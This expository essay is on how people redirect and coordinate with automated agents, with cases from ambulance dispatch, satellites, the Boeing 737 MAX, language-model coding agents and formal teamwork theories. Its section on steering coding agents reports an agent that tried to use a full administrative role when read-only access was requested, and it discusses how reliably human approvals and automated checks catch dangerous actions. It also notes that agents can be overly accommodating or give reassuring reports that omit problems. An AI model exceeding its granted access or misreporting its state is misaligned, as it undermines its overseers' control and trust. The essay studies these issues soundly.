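An off switch is a poor substitute for a way to redirect the machine. Christoffersen and Woods objected to designs that make a person either accept everything the machine does or take over the whole problem without help. People tend to want to step in when the work is hardest, which is also when they most need the help. Suppose a machine agent assigns ambulances during a flood, and the dispatcher hears that a bridge may be under water. If 40 calls are waiting and each takes 90 seconds to assign by hand, switching the agent off leaves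 the dispatcher with an hour of work. Leaving it on may send a patient towards the bridge. Telling the agent to avoid the bridge would take a few seconds.

Several grades of redirection lie between leaving the agent alone and stopping it.

| Grade | What the person changes | What the dispatcher might do |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The information the agent works from | Report that the bridge may be flooded |
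| Constraint | What the agent may do | Forbid routes over the bridge |
| Changed goal | What the agent is trying to achieve | Put dialysis patients ahead of the nearest calls |
| Changed method | How the agent pursues the goal | Have crews meet halfway and transfer patients |
| Partial takeover | Who does part of the work | Assign the intensive-care ambulances by hand |
| Full stop | Whether the agent acts at all | Assign every ambulance by hand |

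People still need the full stop, for instance when nobody can tell what has gone wrong. The lighter grades are useful only if a correction lasts as long as the person intends and changes nothing else. Olson describes a flight computer that changes more than the pilot intends. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, the computer deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent, because its designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction. If air traffic control has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply, and a pilot who doesn't notice the deletion can fail to comply with one.

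### Policies, plays and dashboards

The fourth of the ten challenges, directability, came with a suggested mechanism. A policy is a rule that sits outside the agent's own program, and people can change it while the agent runs. It works like this:

1. A person states what an agent may, must or must not do, and under what conditions. For example, no ambulance may cross the bridge while the river is above four metres.
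2. Before each action, separate software compares the action with the policies in force.
3. If the action breaks a policy, the software blocks it and the agent has to find another.
4. When the person changes the policy, the new version applies to the agent's next action.

People can use a policy to restrain a badly performing agent at once, without rewriting it or needing its cooperation. But a policy can only refer to things the checking software can recognise. The software can easily check a river level, but would have difficulty applying a rule like "don't send an inexperienced crew to a difficult patient". A prohibition also gives the agent no guidance on what to do instead.

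Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman's Playbook lets people tell software what they want done. The idea comes from team sports, where a captain calls a named play and the players already know roughly what it involves. Someone supervising several drones might call "search this area". The software breaks the play into steps, such as flying there, dividing up the ground and scanning it, and works out the details. The supervisor can leave all of that to the software, or specify the route, which drone to use or the order of the steps. The software then plans around those choices or reports that it can't. The supervisor can also change the play after it starts, much as operators in a US robotics contest could pause and edit a robot's step-by-step script.

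In experiments that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2005, people directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They generally did better when they could mix plays with manual control than when they had only one or the other. But a game is a mild test, and deciding how much to delegate takes effort. Someone also has to write the plays beforehand, which limits their use in unexpected events.

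A neural network trained by trial and error is harder to steer, because it contains no rule or play for a person to edit. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe a US Air Force Research Laboratory project that tackled this problem for satellites that inspect other satellites. The operator first chooses between trained networks, such as one that saves fuel and one that saves time, after seeing the path each would fly. The chosen network then proposes thruster commands, and a separate filter checks each one against safety limits. One version of the filter picks the command that

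minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to every safety limit,

where u_des is the command the network wants and u is the command the thrusters receive. In other words, it makes the smallest change that keeps the satellite safe.

The operator steers mainly by changing the limits. On the project's prototype dashboard, each limit is a tile that the operator can switch off, give a new value or drag up or down to change its priority. Suppose the speed limit at a certain distance from the other satellite is 0.5 metres per second, and the network's command would take the speed to 0.8. The filter trims the command to hold the speed at 0.5. If the operator lowers the limit to 0.3, the filter holds the speed at 0.3 without the network being retrained. A timeline shows when and why the filter stepped in, and the operator can override the network with scripted commands.

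Hobbs and colleagues had hoped to let operators change the balance between goals during a mission, but the method was not mature enough. Once an operator has picked a network, the dashboard offers few ways to direct its specific actions other than applying constraints or taking over. The team also found that networks trained with the filter running could come to depend on it, entering risky states that the filter then had to correct, unless the training penalised each correction. An operator who relaxes a limit for such a network may remove a protection it depends on. The screens were mock-ups and the team left operator studies for later, so nobody yet knows how well a person under pressure could steer with them.

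### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Pilots could counteract it for a few seconds at a time or cut power to the part of the tail it moved, but they had no control that turned off the software itself.

According to the FAA (2020), Boeing added MCAS because the MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. These engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, explains that Boeing also wanted the aircraft to handle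 so much like the older model that pilots would need no simulator training.

MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It worked in three steps:

1. It read the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.
2. If the angle was too high, it moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, the full movement took about nine seconds.
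3. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But this reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

A pilot's correction therefore lasted only five seconds if the sensor was faulty. Pilots also could not stop MCAS by pulling back on the control column, which interrupts any automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s. Boeing had disabled this familiar override on the MAX because MCAS had to be able to work against the pilot's pull. The remaining way to stop MCAS was to use either of two cutout switches beside the thrust levers. Either switch cut power to the stabiliser motor, which also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

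On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at lift-off. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and found that his own were wrong. The first officer found the controls too heavy to hold. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, warned that they were diving.

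The crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. The captain then used the cutout switches. When he restored power, the nose dropped again, so he cut the power a second time and the crew flew to Jakarta trimming by hand. He reported three warnings in the aircraft's log, but not the stick shaker, the uncommanded trim or the use of the switches.

The next morning the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610. The stick shaker started at lift-off again, along with warnings that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. They lowered the flaps, which disabled MCAS, but they didn't know that and later raised them again. Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS activated 21 times. The captain kept trimming the nose back up while the first officer looked for and read a checklist about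 unreliable airspeed. Air traffic control, which did not regard a "flight control problem" as an emergency, gave the crew eight heading changes.

Then the captain asked the first officer to take control. The first officer countered MCAS with shorter bursts of trim, and in less than 50 seconds the stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3, close to its nose-down limit. By the end the pull on the column had reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow. The aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute after the first officer took over, killing all 189 people on board.

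The crew had little chance of working out the cause. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. The noise of the stick shaker may have masked the sound of the trim wheel turning. Software should have warned them that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered this error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled a fix for 2020.

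Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but used the trim switch only after about ten. KNKT found this understandable, because pilots react to the force they feel and not to software they can't see. When Boeing tested an unwanted activation in the simulator, it tried a movement of 0.6 degrees but not the full 2.5. Its engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than one, because they assumed pilots would trim each one away. Boeing therefore rated the failure "major" rather than "hazardous", so the rules did not require a more rigorous analysis that could have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

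After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for uncommanded trim. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used the cutout switches but could not trim the aircraft by hand. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also cut the electric trim the pilots needed to bring the nose back up. The flight data indicate that the crew later restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

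The Indonesian investigators named nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing set the events in motion but was not the only cause. Their findings include the miscalibrated sensor, the incomplete log entry and weaknesses in the first officer's training. A US House committee found a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and too little FAA oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. The committee also found that cost and schedule pressure had compromised safety.

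Boeing redesigned MCAS before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in the United States in November 2020. The software now compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It moves the stabiliser only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and only so far that a pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone. The sensor warning works on every aircraft, and pilots receive training on MCAS. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

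Boeing's *737 Updates* says that pilots will "continue to have the ability to override MCAS at any time". They had that ability before the crashes in the sense that the cutout switches existed. The important change is that an ordinary pull on the column is now enough, and the pilot doesn't have to repeat the correction every few seconds.

### Limits on human authority

People sometimes override machines that are right, which is a reason not to always give them the last word. In 2002 two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew received an instruction to climb from their collision-avoidance system and an instruction to descend from a controller, and they followed the controller. The other crew also descended, following an instruction from the same kind of system. The aircraft collided and 71 people died.

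Flight-envelope protection is the best-known case for limiting human authority. On Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, the software normally blocks commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how close the wings are to stalling. The case is strong because engineers know the physical limit in advance, the pilot may have only seconds, and there is almost never a good reason to stall an airliner near the ground.

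In reply, Olson points to research that concluded designers cannot anticipate every situation in which a pilot would have good reason to override the machine. The pilot is still responsible for the flight. Olson cites an Airbus A320 that crashed during a demonstration flight, where he says the pilot could not exceed the programmed limits to avoid the ground. This example gives his argument less support than it seems to, because French investigators attributed the crash to flying too low and too slowly with the engines at idle. An aircraft in that state has little lift to spare, even if the software lets the pilot exceed its limits.

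A more serious objection to hard limits is that they may rely on bad measurements. MCAS, though not strictly envelope protection, shows what can happen when software that can work against a pilot acts on a false reading. A hard limit is therefore easiest to defend when it relies on several independent sensors and stops applying if they disagree. Where the readings are less reliable, a softer limit seems better. On Boeing's 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft nears its limits, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed them. A frightened pilot might do that by mistake, though the extra force makes it less likely.

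The same choice arises in the satellite project, because its filter can screen commands from a human operator as well as from a network. Letting the operator switch off a limit keeps the final decision with a person but requires a deliberate act, which is a reasonable compromise when there is time to switch the limit off.

### Steering language-model agents

A user can redirect a language-model agent in ordinary words, so in principle they can do anything from giving it a hint to stopping it completely. In practice, much of the steering happens through approval prompts, edits to a plan, interruptions and questions from the agent.

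An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse a single action, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether people would catch a dangerous action, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

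An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943 instead of 937, or 89.6 percent. On these figures, asking a person to approve every step adds almost nothing to the automated check. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, accepts that constant prompts wear people down, but points out that the check still misses 11 percent. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, the decline over a session fits the way clinicians at UCSF often overrode their alerts.

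In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return. Organisations can also use the check to enforce policy by adding actions that the agent must never take. At Anthropic, someone once asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, but it tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check caught the mismatch. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible, but it relies on the kind of attention that failed in the experiment, so it will probably work only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

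Reviewing a plan seems to give people a better chance to redirect the agent than reviewing individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. A plan may give people more to disagree with, but it also shows the goal and the method together. A user can delete a step, add a constraint or ask for another approach.

People can correct an agent during a task by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with around 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically lasting about 45 seconds. Anthropic suggests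 that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

These figures are of little use for judging work where mistakes can be grave. They measure how often people stepped in, but not how often they should have or whether they were in time. They also come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, where a user can often undo a mistake. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, but the share could be much higher on a hospital ward. A nurse who interrupts an agent after it has released a drug is too late to stop the dose, so for irreversible actions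 the user has to be able to step in before the agent acts.

The agent can help users redirect it by asking questions at the right time. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of the cases where it stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches. The user can then give a hint or change the method before the agent commits to one. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and an agent that is confident in a mistaken interpretation has no reason to ask.

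Questions also burden a busy person. If the ambulance agent stops all work to ask whether the bridge is open, the dispatcher loses its help, just as if someone had switched it off. The agent should keep assigning the ambulances that don't need the bridge, route the others around it where possible, and show which calls are waiting for an answer.

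## Keeping a shared plan and predicting one another

Suppose the dispatcher types "stay off the bridge" and the ambulance agent replies "understood". The dispatcher means only the bridge by the mill, and only until the water drops, but the agent rules out every bridge in the district for the night. Neither has a reason to ask more, so they discover the mistake only when an ambulance takes a 40-minute detour. The reply confirmed that the agent had received the message, but not how it had interpreted it.

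### Building and checking common ground

People talking to each other usually want better evidence than that. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how something one person says becomes part of two people's common ground when the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". He had spoken the whole question at the start, but he succeeded in asking it only after she had checked its last words with him.

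A listener can give this evidence by saying "uh-huh", by continuing to pay attention, or by making a next move that fits. People stop checking when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. This threshold, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion, varies with the task. A nod will do for gossip, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how partners repair, expand or replace a description that doesn't work until they both accept one.

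Clark and Brennan argue that people try to keep down their combined effort in this. A speaker may offer a rough description because it is quicker to let the listener correct it than to find a perfect one alone. A language-model agent can agree with almost no effort, so its agreement is weak evidence that it has understood. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, warn that such agents can be overly accommodating and give people false confidence. An appropriate next step is better evidence because it is harder to produce by accident. If the ambulance agent had replied "Closing all nine bridges until 6 a.m.; 14 calls will take longer", the dispatcher would have seen the misunderstanding at once.

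Common ground also includes what has happened so far. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a senior anaesthetist who left an operation during a quiet period. The patient's heart rate then fell too low. The resident raised it too far and paged his senior, who came back, glanced at the monitors and remarked that the heart was now fast. The resident replied that this was "better than nice and bradycardic", meaning too slow. From that short reply, the senior understood what he had missed, and the two could start looking for the cause. He could understand it only because both men had the same training and could see the same monitors. An agent that joins a task halfway through, or a person who returns to one after an hour, has also missed earlier events and may have less shared knowledge with which to work out what happened.

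### How each party comes to assume too much

For a message to be useful, the recipient has to notice it, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. Evidence of a later step is good evidence of the earlier ones, since someone who acts on a message has presumably read it. Inferring a later step from an earlier one is risky, because the recipient may not have understood a message that was sent, or even one they opened.

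Klein and colleagues give the example of a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. The airline's dispatcher, who was responsible for about 30 other aircraft, saw a line of thunderstorms ahead of the flight. He agreed a new route with the captain, explained the reason and got approval from the air traffic control centre then handling the aircraft. The matter seemed settled, so he turned to his other flights.

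The next control centre rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the original one. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controller knew about the storms. The controller did not have complete weather data for that area and was concentrating on north–south traffic along Florida's east coast. The captain's agreement gave the controller no reason to think he was missing anything. The dispatcher, the one person who could have explained why the route had changed, didn't know that the centre had changed it back. The aircraft was trapped south of the storms, circling and running low on fuel, until the crew flew through the weather to reach Miami, the only usable airfield in the area.

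In the general pattern, one party wrongly believes that another knows something. The other doesn't realise they ought to know it, so they don't ask, and the first party takes the silence as confirmation. From then on, each explains the other's behaviour using a false assumption, and their explanations diverge further until something happens that makes no sense to one of them.

The same thing can happen when a coding agent's summary of a long conversation drops an instruction such as "never touch the billing records". The user still believes the agent has the instruction, and the agent has no reason to ask about it because no trace of it remains. The longer the agent works well, the more it seems to the user that the instruction is in force.

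Klein and colleagues do not think that procedures can prevent such breakdowns altogether. Team members see different data and interpret them differently, so they continually lose common ground and need to repair it. Good teams agree on roles and routines beforehand, remind one another of assumptions, update anyone who has been away, and treat odd behaviour as a possible sign that someone is missing something.

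The wording of a check matters too. In a simulator study, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge. He knew that a real leak would unbalance the aircraft, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he could hold it level, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. Asking specifically about the aircraft's balance would have told the captain that the leak was real. Asking an agent "is everything going well?" can likewise get a reassuring answer that leaves out a problem the agent is compensating for.

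Asking people to repeat an instruction back helps less than one might expect, because they can repeat it accurately and still misunderstand its purpose. Klein and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose. For the Miami flight, a note attached to the new route saying "avoids thunderstorms" would have reached the second controller even though the dispatcher was busy elsewhere. Having software send the reason along with an instruction is one of the easier improvements a designer can make.

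### Joint commitment

Computer scientists have tried to define exactly what partners owe each other, so that designers could build it into machine agents. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) starts with two drivers in a convoy, one of whom knows the way. The drivers can become separated even if each intends to do their part and knows that the other does too. If the leader makes an odd turn, the follower may conclude that the leader is lost and go off alone. Or the follower may pull over with engine trouble, and the leader may drive on, thinking that the follower now knows the way.

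Their solution is the joint persistent goal. Take a rescuer, R, and a machine agent, M, that flies search drones. A hiker is missing in a valley. Let *p* be "R and M have searched every sector of the valley by dark" and *q* be their reason for searching, "the hiker may still be in the valley". In simplified notation:

JPG(R, M, *p*, *q*) = MB(not *p*) and MG(*p*), and WMG(*p*) until [MB(*p*) or MB(never *p*) or MB(not *q*)]

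MB means that R and M mutually believe something. Each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. MG(*p*) means they mutually believe that both want *p*. WMG(*p*) means they mutually believe that each has a weak goal. A party has a weak goal if it is still trying to achieve *p*, or if it has privately concluded that *p* is true or impossible and is trying to make that mutually known.

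The weak goal obliges M to tell R when the search is complete or can no longer succeed. If the drones finish the last sector at four o'clock, M cannot just land them, because R would keep walking into the dusk. If fog grounds the drones at three, M no longer believes the search can succeed, so its original commitment ends, but it still has to tell R. R can then call for a second team while there is daylight.

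Suppose the hiker's sister phones M's operators to say that he is at home. The search is still possible but now pointless. The 1990 definition treats *q* as an escape clause that releases the pair once both believe the reason has gone, but it doesn't oblige the one who finds out first to tell the other. Cohen and Levesque (1991) added this obligation in *Teamwork*. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise the result as a requirement that partners communicate when an activity is over because the goal is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant.

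R benefits from this even when nothing goes wrong. If a drone disappears behind a ridge, R can keep searching without wondering whether M has given up, because M would have said so. Levesque and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each play safe both end up worse off. Few joint projects would last if each partner left at the first doubt.

The argument depends on messages getting through, and Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that partners can always reach mutual belief. In a mountain valley, messages may be lost. M radios that fog has grounded the drones, but cannot know that R heard until R acknowledges it. R cannot know that the acknowledgement arrived until M acknowledges that, and so on. When any message may be lost, no finite number of acknowledgements produces mutual belief in the strict sense. A working system therefore needs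 a rule for when to stop acknowledging. Following the grounding criterion, it could require a single acknowledgement for a routine update and a full read-back for an order to abandon the search. It also needs a default for when contact is lost. Levesque and colleagues note that the escape clause can include an expiry date, so R and M could agree at the start that both will treat the search as over at five o'clock if they lose contact.

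### SharedPlans

The joint persistent goal specifies when partners may stop, but gives little help with dividing up the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, deal with that in their theory of SharedPlans. A group has a collaborative plan for an action when:

1. its members mutually believe in a way of doing the action, called a recipe, which may be incomplete;
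2. each member intends that the group do the action, and intends that the others succeed in their parts;
3. individuals or subgroups have plans for each part.

The second condition uses two kinds of intention. M intends *to* fly the drones, which commits M to working out how and then doing it. M also intends *that* R search the woods successfully. M cannot do this itself, but the intention gives it a reason to help R and avoid interfering.

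For the valley, the recipe might have three parts. M flies over the open slopes, R walks through the woods, and they check possible sightings together, with a drone hovering over the spot while R climbs to it. Written compactly, the plan is

SP({R, M}, search valley) = M's plan for the slopes + R's plan for the woods + SP({R, M}, check sightings),

together with the mutual beliefs and intentions listed above. M doesn't need to know R's path through every thicket. But both must know the details of the part they do together, and their separate plans must not clash.

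The plan can start out incomplete. At two o'clock the team may not have decided who will look in the old hut. The plan can also lose a part, as when fog grounds the drones and R and M have to find another way to cover the slopes. An agent built to produce a complete plan and then carry it out would be poorly suited to filling these gaps.

The two theories give different answers in some situations.

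| Event | Joint persistent goal | SharedPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Fog grounds the drones | M must make this known to R | M tells R if it believes that doing so will help the search succeed |
| M wants to recharge the drones from the van while R needs the van to reach the woods | M avoids knowingly making R's part impossible, but the theory says little about planning around the clash | M's intention that R succeed leads it to look for a solution, usually by raising the problem |
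| M's operators want it for another search | M may not leave without telling R | M may leave without telling R, unless another of its intentions gives it a reason to explain |

Grosz and Kraus regard the looser rule as an advantage, since people differ in whether they explain themselves when they leave, and designers can build agents of either kind. That flexibility seems wrong for a rescue, where R could spend the last hour of daylight relying on drones that have left. For dangerous work, it would make sense to organise the task as a SharedPlan and add the stricter duty to give notice, which is also part of the Basic Compact. Neither theory gives a way to decide whether a less important message is worth the interruption.

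Both theories describe ideal partners. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents have consistent beliefs and know exactly what they believe and want. But R may forget which sector comes next, mishear a number, or be too tired to notice that the plan has changed. Grosz and Kraus require an agent to believe it can do whatever it intends to do, which they concede is too strong. A rescuer climbing towards a faint cry may doubt that he can reach it and still intend to try. He may also turn back because he is frightened and give some other reason over the radio.

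M can only infer what R believes from evidence, such as an acknowledgement or a change in R's direction, whereas the formula treats mutual belief as something the pair either has or lacks. A practical agent should therefore treat "R knows about the fog" as an estimate and check again if R's behaviour stops fitting it, for example if R waits at a meeting point for a drone that isn't coming.

### When a partner adapts

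A shared plan leaves many details open, so partners have to fill them in by predicting each other. Adaptation can make this harder. Suppose M learns over several searches that R is slow on steep ground and begins to cover the steep sectors for him. This helps as long as R knows M is doing it. But then R is fitter on the next search, and M goes back to leaving those sectors to him. R, who is used to the help, walks past them, and nobody searches them.

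Klein and colleagues see another problem in this trade-off between adaptability and predictability. People may become reluctant to change their own habits if the machine keeps adjusting to them, because two parties adapting to each other at once can be confusing. Machines should probably still adapt, since a rigid one would fit few situations well. A designer can keep constant the behaviour that people plan around, such as who covers which area, and let the agent adapt in matters that affect only its own part, such as the height at which a drone flies. When the agent has to change behaviour that people plan around, it can announce the change first.

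A machine that behaves the same way every time can still surprise people, because predictability also depends on what they expect. One flight computer, for example, always deletes altitude restrictions when a pilot enters a new runway. A human copilot would have remembered the restrictions, and pilots expected the computer to keep them too. In a simulator study that Klein and colleagues describe, four of 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the other 14, 12 noticed too late to avoid breaking the restrictions.

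It is unclear whether machines should therefore fail in the ways people do. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested a related idea with 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, with the failures all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. The participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams, which people would find stranger, and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

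Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine that is unlike them if they can see the pattern in its failures, just as they rely on a calculator without expecting it to hold a conversation. The experiment does not establish this, because bids measure how much people wanted to use the tool, not whether they could predict its next failure. But it gives designers some reason to make a machine's limits easy to learn before trying to make those limits humanlike.

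### Updates that undo what people have learned

People who learn a machine's limits can lose the benefit overnight when its maker installs a better version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, propose a way to measure this. Their compatibility score is

C = cases that both the old and new models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right.

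Suppose the old model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 850, including 720 of the original 800.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The new model is right on 720 of the 800 cases the old model got right, so compatibility is 720 ÷ 800 = 0.90. It fixes 130 errors but introduces 80, all in cases where users had learned to trust the model. With the old model, an ideal user who knows which 200 cases it gets wrong and checks those by hand lets no errors through. After the update, this user still accepts the other 800 answers unchecked, so 80 errors get through, even though the model's accuracy has risen from 80 to 85 percent.

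A score of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds. With these accuracies, the lowest possible score is 0.81, if all 150 of the new model's errors fell among the 800 cases. If its errors were unrelated to the old model's, the expected score would be 0.85. A developer who reports compatibility should therefore also report these two figures.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with an online game. Players judged 150 objects with the help of an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. They could accept its answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no gain or loss. Always accepting would earn nothing on average, so players had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, some players received an AI that was right 85 percent of the time. When the update only removed errors, they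 did better. When it also introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than players whose AI was not updated, because they had to learn the AI's limits again. With these payoffs, the ideal user above would earn $32 per 1,000 cases with the old model, but only $16 with the new one until they noticed the change.

The game was artificial, since players had no skill of their own at the task, but incompatible updates are also easy to produce with real data. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every model more accurate, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a model of hospital deaths, which got 60 percent of the old model's correct cases wrong. Most updates add less data than this, so they probably cause less incompatibility.

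Developers can reduce it by changing what they train the new model to do. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the usual measure of error:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right.

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily relative to old ones. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. In medicine it may be right to accept some incompatibility, since keeping a less accurate model also harms patients. A hospital could then tell its staff which kinds of cases the new version handles worse.

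The score counts a missed sepsis case the same as a trivial error. It also reflects what the old model got right, which may differ from what a particular user had learned to trust. And it can only be calculated when each case has a clear right answer, which much of a language-model agent's work doesn't have. A team that uses such an agent could still run a fixed set of its own tasks on the old and new versions and look closely at every task that only the old version completed.

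### Training agents for unfamiliar partners

All this assumes the person has time to learn how the machine behaves. In an emergency, people may have to work with an agent they have never worked with before. Researchers have tried to train agents for this, mostly in games.

The simplest training method is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. It works well for games such as chess, where a strong player can beat opponents of any style. In cooperative tasks, however, two copies can settle on an arbitrary convention that a new partner may not share. Suppose two agents score 10 if they pass on the same side of a corridor and 0 if they collide. A pair that always keeps left scores 10. If one of them meets a stranger who is equally likely to keep left or right, it averages 5, and its training has not prepared it for the collisions.

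In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues tested how well trained agents cooperate with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering soup. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, who did not move as the agents expected. The researchers then recorded people playing together, fitted a model that imitated them, and trained new agents to play with that model. These agents did better with real people. The method needs recordings of people doing the task, and the model can imitate people poorly in situations that the recordings seldom cover.

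A third method is to train an agent with varied partners. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues trained many agents by self-play from different random starting points and kept copies from early in training, when the agents were still clumsy. They then trained a new agent to work with the whole collection. People scored higher with it than with agents trained by self-play or alongside a model that imitated human players, and they preferred it as a partner. The new agent had trained with partners that used many conventions and had different levels of skill, so it could not rely on any one convention or skill level.

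In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead, training agents with a single partner across a very large number of generated layouts. These agents cooperated better with real people than agents trained by competing methods. An agent that faces a new kitchen every time cannot memorise a routine for one layout, and seems to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of the other cook's way.

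A team can score well without cooperating. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, for example, two players can each make their own soup and never need a shared plan. In 2025, Upasana Biswas and colleagues measured how much trained agents and their human partners relied on each other's actions in the game. They found very little reliance, and a team's score was a poor guide to how much there was.

Language-model agents have learned a great deal about human conventions from text, and in the kitchen they can ask a partner which side to pass on. *Collab-Overcooked*, a 2025 test by Haochen Sun and colleagues, gave pairs of such agents cooking tasks that neither could finish alone. The agents were good at understanding the goal but weaker at starting a collaboration and adapting as it went on. Those models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.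 The test also paired machines with machines, and two copies of one model may understand each other more easily than a person would understand them.

### How far a kitchen resembles a rescue

Grosz and Kraus also used cooking as their main example, with two people making dinner. They chose it because readers know the task and because it involves limited resources, incomplete knowledge and negotiation, as repair or rescue work does. The *Overcooked* experiments keep the limited resources and the need for good timing but lose most of the rest, because both players can see the whole kitchen, the recipe is fixed, and neither has to work out what the other knows. The Miami flight could not have gone wrong in such a setting, because everyone would have seen the storm.

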